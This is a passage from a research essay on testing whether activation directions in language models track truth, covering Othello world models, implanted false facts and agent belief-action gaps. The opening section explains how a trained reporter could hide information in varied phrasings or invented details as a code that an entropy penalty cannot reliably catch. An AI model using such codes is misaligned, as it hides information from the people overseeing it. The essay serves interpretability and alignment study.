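Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalizing the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. If the true answer to a question is "yes" in 90% of scenes, honest answers have an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Choosing at random among eight equivalent phrasings adds $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so the penalty would discourage this code. But if "yes" and "no" are equally common, an honest answer and a coded one both have an entropy of one bit, so the penalty is the same for both. The three researchers accept that the penalty doesn't solve the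 problem in general.

According to the Alignment Research Center, the harder cases involve details that can't be determined from the footage. A reporter could make up what is happening on the dark side of the moon and use the made-up details as a code. When tampering is possible, the footage can't establish whether it has happened, so even the answer to "Has anyone doctored the camera?" could become part of a code.

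In another proposal, the predictor hands some of its work to a system that reasons as people do. The predictor could describe a fictional room where a computer runs exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and the other system would carry out that calculation to find out what happens next. The description would be very useful to the predictor but have almost nothing to do with the actual room.

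Codes like these develop because training rewards the reporter for passing on information. They threaten the flipping test less, as long as nobody trains the model to pass that test.

### Editing the board in a game of Othello

The clearest experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. A network trained without a quarter of all possible games did almost as well, so memorization alone doesn't explain this accuracy.

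A two-layer probe read the board from the activations and got 1.7% of squares wrong at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then picked one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe read the opposite color. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

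Judged against the new board, the model's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have taken those answers from a remembered game. This is an especially clear example of a content-appropriate change, because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal.

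Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) attributes this to probing for the wrong variable. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes were right at most 75% of the time for black and white, but 99.6% of the time for "mine" and "yours". Adding one of these directions to the activations flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding another direction erased a disc with an average of 0.02.

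A direction for "black" would have to reverse after every move. A search for a truth direction could fail in the same way if, for example, a model stores whether a claim supports the side the model is arguing for.

Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves by then. But editing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model still relied on that representation.

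The Othello experiments show that editing a model's picture of the world can change its predictions. They don't show that such an edit can rule out a human-simulation feature, because the model had no such feature, since the training games contain no opinions about the position, mistaken or otherwise.

### Good predictions without the expected variable

Small changes to the rules can make these edits fail. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same network on simplified versions of Othello and measured the success of each edit with an index:

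$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is the distance between the model's prediction and the correct prediction for the original board, and $d_{\text{new}}$ is the distance to the correct prediction for the edited board. Both count only squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. An index of $+1$ means the prediction fits the edited board perfectly, and $-1$ means it still fits the original. Probe skill in the table runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect reading. The edits use the linear probe.

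| Where a disc may go | Do discs change color? | Probe skill | Edit Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it encloses opposing discs | Yes | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Next to a disc of its own color | Yes | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Next to a disc of its own color | No | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Where it encloses opposing discs | No | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The probe is perfect in the one version where the edit does nothing. In that version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its color and the model never needs to represent color separately. In the version above it, legal moves do depend on color, but the edit still fails. A second method, which computes whole activations from a board position, worked there when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game. So a failed edit along a probe's direction doesn't prove that the model lacks the information or can't use it.

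Brodjian and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulated world where two discs drift across a plane and the model receives only a row of eight brightness values as its picture of them. A linear probe read the discs' positions and velocities well (0.886), but using the probe to move a disc barely affected the next predicted picture (+0.21). They suspect that the model extrapolates from recent pictures without working out where the discs are.

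They then changed the training so that each new picture came from a different viewpoint, and gave the model that viewpoint only after its internal state was fixed. Edits with the linear probe now worked much better (+0.55). The gain disappeared when the model could access the earlier pictures while producing the new one.

Their explanation is that a model has to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different predictions under some future input. A summary of the pictures is enough when the viewpoint is fixed, but a record of where things are becomes more useful when there are many possible viewpoints. Similarly, a model that only has to predict the scale's reading could store "12 kg", but storing "empty" is more useful if the model might also have to predict how the crate sounds when someone knocks on it. Experimenters should therefore ask the model to predict several kinds of observation.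 This may still not force a language model to store the fact in one place, because it has access to the earlier text, much as the model in the simulation had access to earlier pictures.

A model can also predict accurately with a poor grasp of the underlying laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well, then trained it further on a few examples of the forces between bodies. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. Their Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

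Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, take a more favorable view. They recovered the board layout from seven language models trained on Othello. This is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' result, because the board can be decoded from a model even if the model relies on something coarser when it learns a new task. The successful board edits are also consistent with that result, because they concern the task the network already performs.

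A flip should affect later predictions as well as the next one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this in a network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They edited one object's velocity in the network's 192-number internal state, then let it predict the next 12 steps without further help. Changing the state along only four directions was enough to produce the right new trajectories. Random edits and edits aimed at a different target served as controls. Edits to an object's position failed these specificity checks. The network had trained on examples with altered velocities, so the result may not carry over to models trained without them.

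In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used a weaker test on models that predict the screen of the Atari game Breakout. Stronger pushes along a probe's direction for the ball changed the predictions more, but Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

Success with one kind of prediction may not extend to another. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the directions carrying an object's motion were nearly at right angles to those involved in judging whether events are physically possible.

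### Situations described in language

Few sentences come with explicit rules for what should follow from an edit. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, addressed this by using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". "He" refers to Paul in the first sentence and George in the second. To know this, a reader needs some idea of how phone calls work, which psychologists call a situation model.

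The researchers hid the pronoun and had ALBERT, a model that fills in missing words, choose between the two names. They then replaced its activation at one word and layer with the activation from the other sentence. They measured the effect as an odds ratio. If the odds of Paul over George are 4 to 1 before the swap and 1 to 2 after it, the ratio is $4 / 0.5 = 8$.

Swapping the activations at the final word in early layers switched the answer, as expected, since this is nearly the same as changing the word. In the middle layers, swaps elsewhere in the sentence began to affect the answer, sometimes even at the comma, and later at the names. Of the model's 64 attention heads, which move information between words, 23 had a measurable effect. Swaps between synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", had no measurable effect. When grammar alone settled the answer, as in "They tried to call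 George but … weren't", the information moved more directly from the verb to the pronoun.

Yamakoshi and colleagues are unsure whether they found a situation model. ALBERT might rely on associations between words, as when "tasty" suggests a pie over a boat, although a further analysis made this seem unlikely. It was also weak at the task, getting both sentences right in only 31.5% of pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The swapped activations may carry little more than a pointer to one of the names. The experiment is better evidence that the model carries context through the sentence than that it uses a representation of a phone call.

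*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. In this later study, 142 people and 46 language models completed short everyday scenarios. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", but people and models often choose "warmer". People's accuracy also depended on the food, with 79% answering correctly for coffee and fewer than 1% for stew.

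To find out why models make these human mistakes, the researchers looked for attention heads that respond to relevant relations, such as north or south, and heads that respond to irrelevant content, such as a painting or a mountain. Then they switched heads off. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, switching off the content-sensitive heads soon made the answers less like people's. Switching off the heads that track abstract relations had less effect than switching off random ones. The pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way.

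This doesn't show that models predict events without a picture of the world. The main measure was similarity to people, who were right only 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time, and its answers were less like people's. The researchers also stress that the models contain abstract representations. However, removing content-sensitive heads also hurt accuracy more, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Some correct predictions therefore probably depend on associations between words.

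If a model predicts "warmer" because the text mentions stew and a stove, flipping "the stew is on the stove" from true to false may not change the prediction, even if the direction used is the right one. As with reasoning steps, it helps to first edit the text so that the stew is on the table and check whether the prediction changes.

### What the scale reads and what the inspector writes

Nearly all of a language model's predictions are in some sense about what somebody writes. The important difference is whether those words depend on the facts or on the writer's beliefs. The table uses the earlier example of crate 14, which is empty but which the inspector believes is full because of the doctored camera.

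| What the model has to predict | No flip | World-model feature flipped | Human-simulation feature flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry in the scale's automatic log | 12 kg | 212 kg | 12 kg |
| The inspector's estimate before the weighing | 212 kg | 212 kg | 12 kg |
| The number the inspector copies from the scale | 12 kg | 212 kg | 12 kg |

The inspector writes both the estimate and the copied number, but only the estimate depends on what the inspector believes. Prompts about the log or the copied number can therefore identify the world-model feature, and the estimate can serve as a control.

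The prompt should make clear which of the two it asks for. When Steele and colleagues asked about the cup whose color Anna gets wrong, in a question that mentioned neither her belief nor reality, models usually gave the real color. But a model may give the real answer even when the question is about a belief. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a prompt in which a speaker falsely believes that hydrogen has atomic number 3. When asked what the speaker thinks, the model answered 1, the correct atomic number. It switched to 3 only when the researchers amplified an attention head that handles other people's beliefs. The inspector's estimate would be a poor control for such a model.

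*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) found attention heads that respond whenever a representation differs from the current state of the world, whether that representation is a character's belief, a photograph or a variable in a computer program. Asking what an outdated photograph shows may therefore engage much the same mechanism as asking what the inspector believes, so the photograph is no substitute for a scale, even though it is a physical object.

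The stew story allows a similar comparison without any deception. One prompt could ask whether a thermometer in the stew will show a higher or lower temperature in ten minutes, and another could ask what most people would answer after reading the story quickly. A model that distinguishes the two questions should answer "lower" to the first and "warmer" to the second. If the experimenter then changes the model's belief about where the stew is from the table to the stove, the thermometer prediction should change to "higher" and the prediction about people should stay the same.

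## Actions and decisions that depend on what the model takes to be true

A thermometer can show whether a prediction about the stew's temperature was right, but judging the decision to turn on the stove requires knowing whether anyone wants hot stew.

Suppose the warehouse agent thinks there is a 30% chance that crate 14 is empty. Ordering pumps that nobody needs costs $100 in storage, and running out of pumps costs $400. Ordering then has an expected cost of 0.7 × $100 = $70, and waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × $400 = $120, so the agent should order. If running out cost only $150, the expected cost of waiting would be $45, and the agent should wait even though its belief is the same. An experimenter who doesn't know the costs can't infer the belief from whether the agent orders, or predict how a flip should change that decision.

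### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

One solution is to state the downsides of each choice in the prompt. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) did this to test whether a model decides as if it had a single degree of belief about each case. The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models decided whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, worked out who was the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

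For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three were about how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf. The other 13 required a decision, and 12 of these specified when to act, using a minimum probability, penalties for the two possible mistakes, or a bet. A bet that wins $r$ points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the event's probability is above $1/(r+1)$, which is 20% when $r = 4$.

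Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one number $z$, between 0 and 1, represents the degree of belief about a case. For each yes-or-no decision $j$,

$$\text{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $a_j = 1$ means "yes" and $\text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$ is the logarithm of the odds. The constant $\alpha_j$ helps set the degree of belief at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the answer changes around that point. With $\alpha_j = 2.77$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the change happens at $z = 0.2$. A language model that fits this curve takes the bet 75% of the time when $z = 0.3$ and 16% of the time when $z = 0.1$.

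The test was to infer $z$ from the three probability answers and use it to predict the 13 decisions, then to infer $z$ from the decisions and predict the probability answers. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. They remained accurate when the statistical model was fitted to only two of the three areas and two of the three ways of stating when to act. Adding a second hidden number didn't help. Weaker language models were less consistent, and often said "yes" only at a higher probability if the prompt presented the decision as a bet.

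So capable models decide much as if they had one degree of belief per case. We can't tell from this whether the decisions depend on a world-model feature or a report-driving one, because the two would agree in these tasks. The statistical model assumes that the reported probability varies around $z$. In the best language models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers.

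Suppose the warehouse camera works, and the agent reports a 30% chance that crate 14 is empty and bets accordingly. It might use one internal estimate for both the report and the bets, decide what to report and then bet to match, or work out what the inspector would think and use that for both. The agent would give the same sixteen answers in all three cases, and asking about more bets wouldn't help tell them apart.

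If the camera is doctored, an echoing agent reports a very low chance that the crate is empty but still bets that it is empty. This shows that the bets depend on something besides the report, but not which direction represents it. Smolin and Wilder don't specify the internal mechanism, but suggest that a precise description of the behavior gives researchers something to look for in the activations.

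Their curves could also help evaluate a push along a candidate direction. If the push raises the agent's degree of belief from 15% to 25%, the agent should start taking bets that are worth taking only when that degree of belief is above 20%. It should still accept bets with thresholds of 5% and 10% and refuse those with a threshold of 33%. As with other yes-or-no answers, some prompts should reverse the question by asking whether to decline the bet.

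The experimenter should also measure the report and the bets after the same reasoning text. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the reported probability depended on which reasoning text the model wrote. A report and a bet from separate runs may therefore differ only because the model reasoned differently in each run.

### Acting on an implanted fact

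Another way to separate belief from its rivals is to change the belief and see what follows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, usually one at a time. Some were absurd, for example that bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others were subtle technical errors or false accounts of recent events, such as Kansas voters approving an amendment in 2022 that they had in fact rejected. The researchers compared three methods:

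- **Prompting** puts the false fact in the instructions before the conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the most effective one.
- **Mechanistic editing** changes the weights of one layer so that a subject, such as the right temperature for cakes, leads to a new object, such as 450°F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

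They then tested whether the model used the false fact in tasks that didn't ask about it. In the cake example, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Another asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which would depend on oven temperature. A third asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and training on documents usually made models use the false facts, though less often when the facts were absurd. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to make models use the false facts.

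The oven code is a good test because its temperature should change from 350 to 450 if the model believes the false fact. The estimates are harder to interpret. One example pairs the false fact that traders unconsciously prefer prices in Fibonacci ratios with the task of estimating tuition revenue from graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents estimated $66 million. The prompted model cited the false fact and estimated $23 million, while the mechanistically edited model didn't use it and estimated $23.4 million.

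An answer can mention a false fact without the result depending on it. This matters especially for the models trained on documents, because they sometimes mentioned the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the documents with a special prefix made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

### Using a fact without believing it

Prompted models used the false facts in the tasks but often gave them up when challenged. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed.

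A prompted model can therefore write code for a 450°F oven while it still has the information that cakes bake at 350°F. This is experimental evidence for the earlier objection about supposition. Even a sensible result in a practical task doesn't prove that the model believes the premise.

A truth direction found in the usual way may not reveal the difference, because it can evidently follow whatever the model is going along with in the conversation. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted facts. It classified most of the prompted falsehoods as true, and the facts they replaced as false.

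They then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, trained probes specifically to tell the false facts from true statements, and tested each probe on a fact it hadn't seen in training. The probes marked most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that a prompted model "knows" the statements are false. They may be right, but they also warn that a model can represent two statements differently without disbelieving either. One of their stricter probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for normal or unsurprising things. The generated documents often described the false facts as surprising, and the probe may have detected this.

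This leaves two kinds of candidate truth direction, one that marks a prompted falsehood as true and one that marks it as false. When a prompted model writes code for a 450°F oven, I expect the code to depend on the first kind, even if the second is closer to what the model believes. This is a guess, because Slocum and colleagues didn't push activations along either kind of direction.

An experimenter may be able to tell pretending from belief by adding a task in which pretending would hurt someone. In another experiment, a model told to pretend that a false claim was true did so convincingly in ordinary questions. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, however, it used the subtle falsehoods and the false accounts of older events much less than the models trained on documents did. This test only works if the model treats the harm as real.

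Training doesn't always produce a consistent belief. One model was trained on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. If a candidate direction affected the solutions but not the criticism, the direction might still be correct, and the model's belief might vary between the two tasks.

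Implanted facts are still useful for testing truth directions, because the experimenter knows what the model has been taught and what should follow from it. For example, in a model trained on the cake documents, pushing "Cakes bake at 450°F" towards false along the truth direction should change the temperature in its oven code back to 350°F. Changing the model's training or prompt, as Slocum and colleagues did, shows only that the code depends on the implanted fact in some way.

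### When actions don't follow beliefs

An agent can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), using GPT-OSS 20B in a small maze drawn in text. The agent had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze and whether it had the key, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 attempts.

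They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and combined the results into a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$. They also estimated how much the agent valued each state, by finding values that made its actual moves as likely as possible. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the value of the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$. The expected regret of the agent's move is how much value it loses, on average, compared with the best move in each state:

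$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s, a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[Q(s, a)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. Some of this loss is unavoidable for an agent that isn't sure where it is. Okcu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[Q(s, a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[Q(s, a)\right]$$

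$$I = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s, a')\right] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[Q(s, a')\right]$$

The belief-action gap $R$ is what the agent loses by not choosing the best move given its own belief. The value of information $I$ is what the agent would gain, on average, from learning the true state before it moves.

As an invented example, suppose the agent is 80% sure it is at position A and thinks it might otherwise be at B.

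| Move | Value at A (80%) | Value at B (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |

If the agent goes right, the gap is $4.0 - 2.6 = 1.4$. An agent that knew its position would go up at A and right at B and have an expected value of 5, so the information is worth $5 - 4 = 1$. The expected regret is the gap plus the value of the information, $1.4 + 1 = 2.4$.

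Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities once when the agent had to move immediately and once after it had reasoned.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by over 40%, even though the probes decoded the agent's state less accurately after it had reasoned. The position probe's top prediction was within one step of the correct position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. So the agent's moves seem to have become more consistent with its belief without the belief becoming more precise.

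I would not put much weight on the size of the fall. Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's values separately before and after reasoning, then judged the same moves they had used to make those estimates. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A better fit tends to make the moves look more consistent with the values, even if the agent's use of its belief hasn't changed.

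More direct evidence comes from cases where the agent answered questions about the maze correctly and still moved badly. In three cases, it correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The researchers also tracked which move the agent preferred as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, it answered all six questions about the current state correctly. These answers came from separate runs, though, so the agent may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

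A gap like this makes failed flipping tests harder to interpret. If the agent walks into a wall it has correctly identified, flipping its belief about the wall may not change the move either. The remedy is again to edit the text first, here the maze, and keep only the decisions where that edit changes the move. The agent typically settled on its final choice about halfway through its reasoning, so a push after that point may come too late to change it.

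### Changing the words and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues found that the agent's written reasoning strongly influenced its moves. When they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the agent gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move the reasoning had originally led to, and 13–17% to the move originally chosen for the prompt. They could often change the agent's move by adding one sentence to its reasoning, saying that it should double-check and that its second choice was the correct move. The agent always switched if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and switched 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

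This sentence recommends a move but gives no new fact about the maze, so it tests whether the agent follows conclusions that appear to be its own. The experimenter could test whether the move depends on a belief by adding "There is a wall above me" and checking whether the agent finds another route.

Editing activations had much less effect. When the researchers pushed the activations at the last twelve tokens of the reasoning along a direction associated with a particular move, the agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with an equally large push in a random direction. Replacing the activations at all twelve tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

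This experiment didn't test a truth direction, because the direction concerned which way to move, not where the agent was or whether it had the key. Even if the push had worked, it would only have shown that pushing towards "right" makes the agent go right. Okcu and colleagues also point out that they had no direction known to work in this model, so they can't rule out that the agent uses the information at that point in its reasoning.

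*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) comes closer to the test we need. It describes shifting models' activations along directions for hidden facts in games and checking whether the models' moves change as they should. The effects were consistent but small, and for GPT-OSS 20B in a version of Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, the success rate was about the 50% expected by chance. Poor directions may partly explain this, since the probes that supplied them also detected those facts poorly.

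Stated verdicts are much easier to change. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing activations along truth directions switched the answer between "yes" and "no" in almost all cases for most of the models, with Qwen as the main exception. The two experiments used different directions and tasks, so they don't show that the same feature controls reports but not actions. If a single direction did behave this way, it might only affect what the model reports, or it might represent a belief that the model uses poorly when it acts.

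### Strengthening the answer the model rejected

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues had more success in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), though their "actions" were final answers to questions. In one task, the prompt falsely claims that New York is the capital of France and asks for the capital, and the model reasons before answering. In the other, the model works out what a pronoun refers to.

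To find out which answer is stronger at each point in the model's reasoning, they copied an activation from that point into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the activation. They call an answer present in this way a belief, and its average presence over the reasoning "belief dominance".

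They took an activation in which only the rejected answer was present and repeatedly added it during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They counted a success whenever the relative score of the two answers moved in the intended direction, even if the model still gave its original answer. In Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the task and on which answer they amplified, compared with 50% expected by chance. Noise and unrelated activations had no similar effect. The final answer could also change when they kept the reasoning text fixed, so the effect didn't depend entirely on what the model had written.

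This is good evidence that the final answer depends on something the model represents while it reasons. But finding that "New York" becomes more likely after amplifying "New York" doesn't show a change in what the model takes to be true about France. It resembles suppressing the word "umbrella" in the earlier example. A better test would be to ask whether a diplomat should fly to Charles de Gaulle or JFK airport for a meeting in the French capital. If the model picks JFK, the experimenter should also ask where to fly for a meeting in Germany, to check that the amplification hasn't just made answers related to New York more likely in general.

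Their measure also responds to instructions. Paris and New York were about equally dominant when Gemma was told to trust its own knowledge over the user's claim, but New York was much more dominant when Gemma was told to treat the user as authoritative. An instruction to agree with someone is not evidence about the capital of France, so the measure probably reflects the answer the model is preparing as well as what it takes to be true. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that a belief in their sense need not be something the model holds true.

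Whether the agent has the key in Okcu and colleagues' maze would be a better target for an intervention. Before the agent reasoned, a linear probe was 100% accurate at detecting whether it had the key, even in states the probe wasn't trained on. If the agent doesn't have the key and an experimenter flips this feature, the agent should head for the door instead of the key. If the shortest routes to the key and the door start with the same move, the agent should make that move either way.

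The prompt also states whether the agent has the key, so the experimenter would have to push at that statement as well as at the end of the prompt. It would be best to flip the agent's belief only from "no key" to "key", because an agent that believes it has lost its key has no sensible destination once the key is off the map.

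## Whether reports and reasoning draw on the same representation

If an experimenter flips the maze agent's representation from "no key" to "key" and the agent heads for the door, it will probably also answer "yes" when asked whether it has the key. A belief about the key would have both effects, but so would a feature that drives the agent's reports and that the agent also uses to plan its route.

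The case for testing truth directions on reasoning, predictions and actions depends on a model reasoning with different features from those that drive its reports. If the features are the same, a direction that changes the model's answers will usually change its reasoning too, so testing the reasoning adds little.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the directions behind the reports of Claude models, then tested whether the models' reasoning depends on those directions. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people can report a piece of information and reason with it once it enters a shared "workspace" that many processes in the brain can read.

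### Directions that make a word more likely

The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction at each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of a final activation per small change in each number of an earlier one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 samples of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

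where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The model's output matrix $W_U$ turns final activations into a score for every possible next token. Each row of the product $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction that belongs to one token. On average, a small push along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", either immediately or later in the text.

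Averaging over many texts matters because the result from a single text can be misleading. In a question about how many legs an animal has, pushing an activation towards "spider" may mostly raise the score of "8". Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects largely cancel out, leaving the model with a general tendency to output "spider".

Every direction that the lens finds is therefore report-driving to some extent, by construction. To find out whether the model also reasons with these directions, the researchers exchanged one concept for another:

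$$h' = h + \alpha V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

The matrix $V$ holds the directions for the two concepts, $c$ holds the amount of each in the activation, $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, if an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", a swap with $\alpha = 1$ leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". With $\alpha = 2$, the swap overshoots, leaving $-2$ of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant". The swap doesn't change anything in the activation outside these two directions.

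### Swapping an unspoken step

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

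These changes fit the meaning of the new concept, since a direction that only made the model say "ant" would not produce a 6. But the "ant" direction might contain a little of the direction for "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

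Neel Nanda, the first author of the 2023 Othello study, considers another explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's invitation. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might arrive at Paris in one step by combining a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city. Swapping France for China would then change the answer without changing any intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the country was more effective than swapping the answer in the layers where the model should be partway through the problem.

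Nanda and two colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. They also found only a weak effect on reports. They reproduced the result of a test in which the model worked across languages, but not the results on planning rhymes and mental arithmetic. Nanda still accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a space that the lens can partly read. The evidence that reasoning depends on these particular directions is strong for Claude and mixed for Qwen.

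### One concept, several questions

If a representation serves many purposes, one intervention on it should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. For example, they made the same swap, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China", in prompts asking for the country's capital, main language or continent. All three answers became correct for China.

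Across all categories, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none for number words. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101.

Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their lens directions before the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers somewhere else, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the words for them. A truth direction could fail to affect reasoning for either reason, and the failure alone wouldn't show which.

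The same kind of swap can change a decision. In one experiment, the model had chosen option A and learned that the result made it happy or sad, then had to choose again. At the end of the prompt, the lens directions for words like "repeat" were active in the happy case, and those for words like "switch" were active in the sad case. Swapping these activations reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda found this one of the most convincing results, because there is no obvious reason for the model to represent a plan at a full stop in the prompt unless it uses the plan later.

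### Clamping the reportable part

These experiments show that lens directions affect both reports and reasoning. A model might also represent the same concept along other directions that affect both just as much. To check, the researchers derived a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about that concept. They then split each direction into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

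The reproducible part made up only about 6–7% of the variance of the concepts in the report experiment, where the model was asked to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and about 10–15% in the two-step questions.

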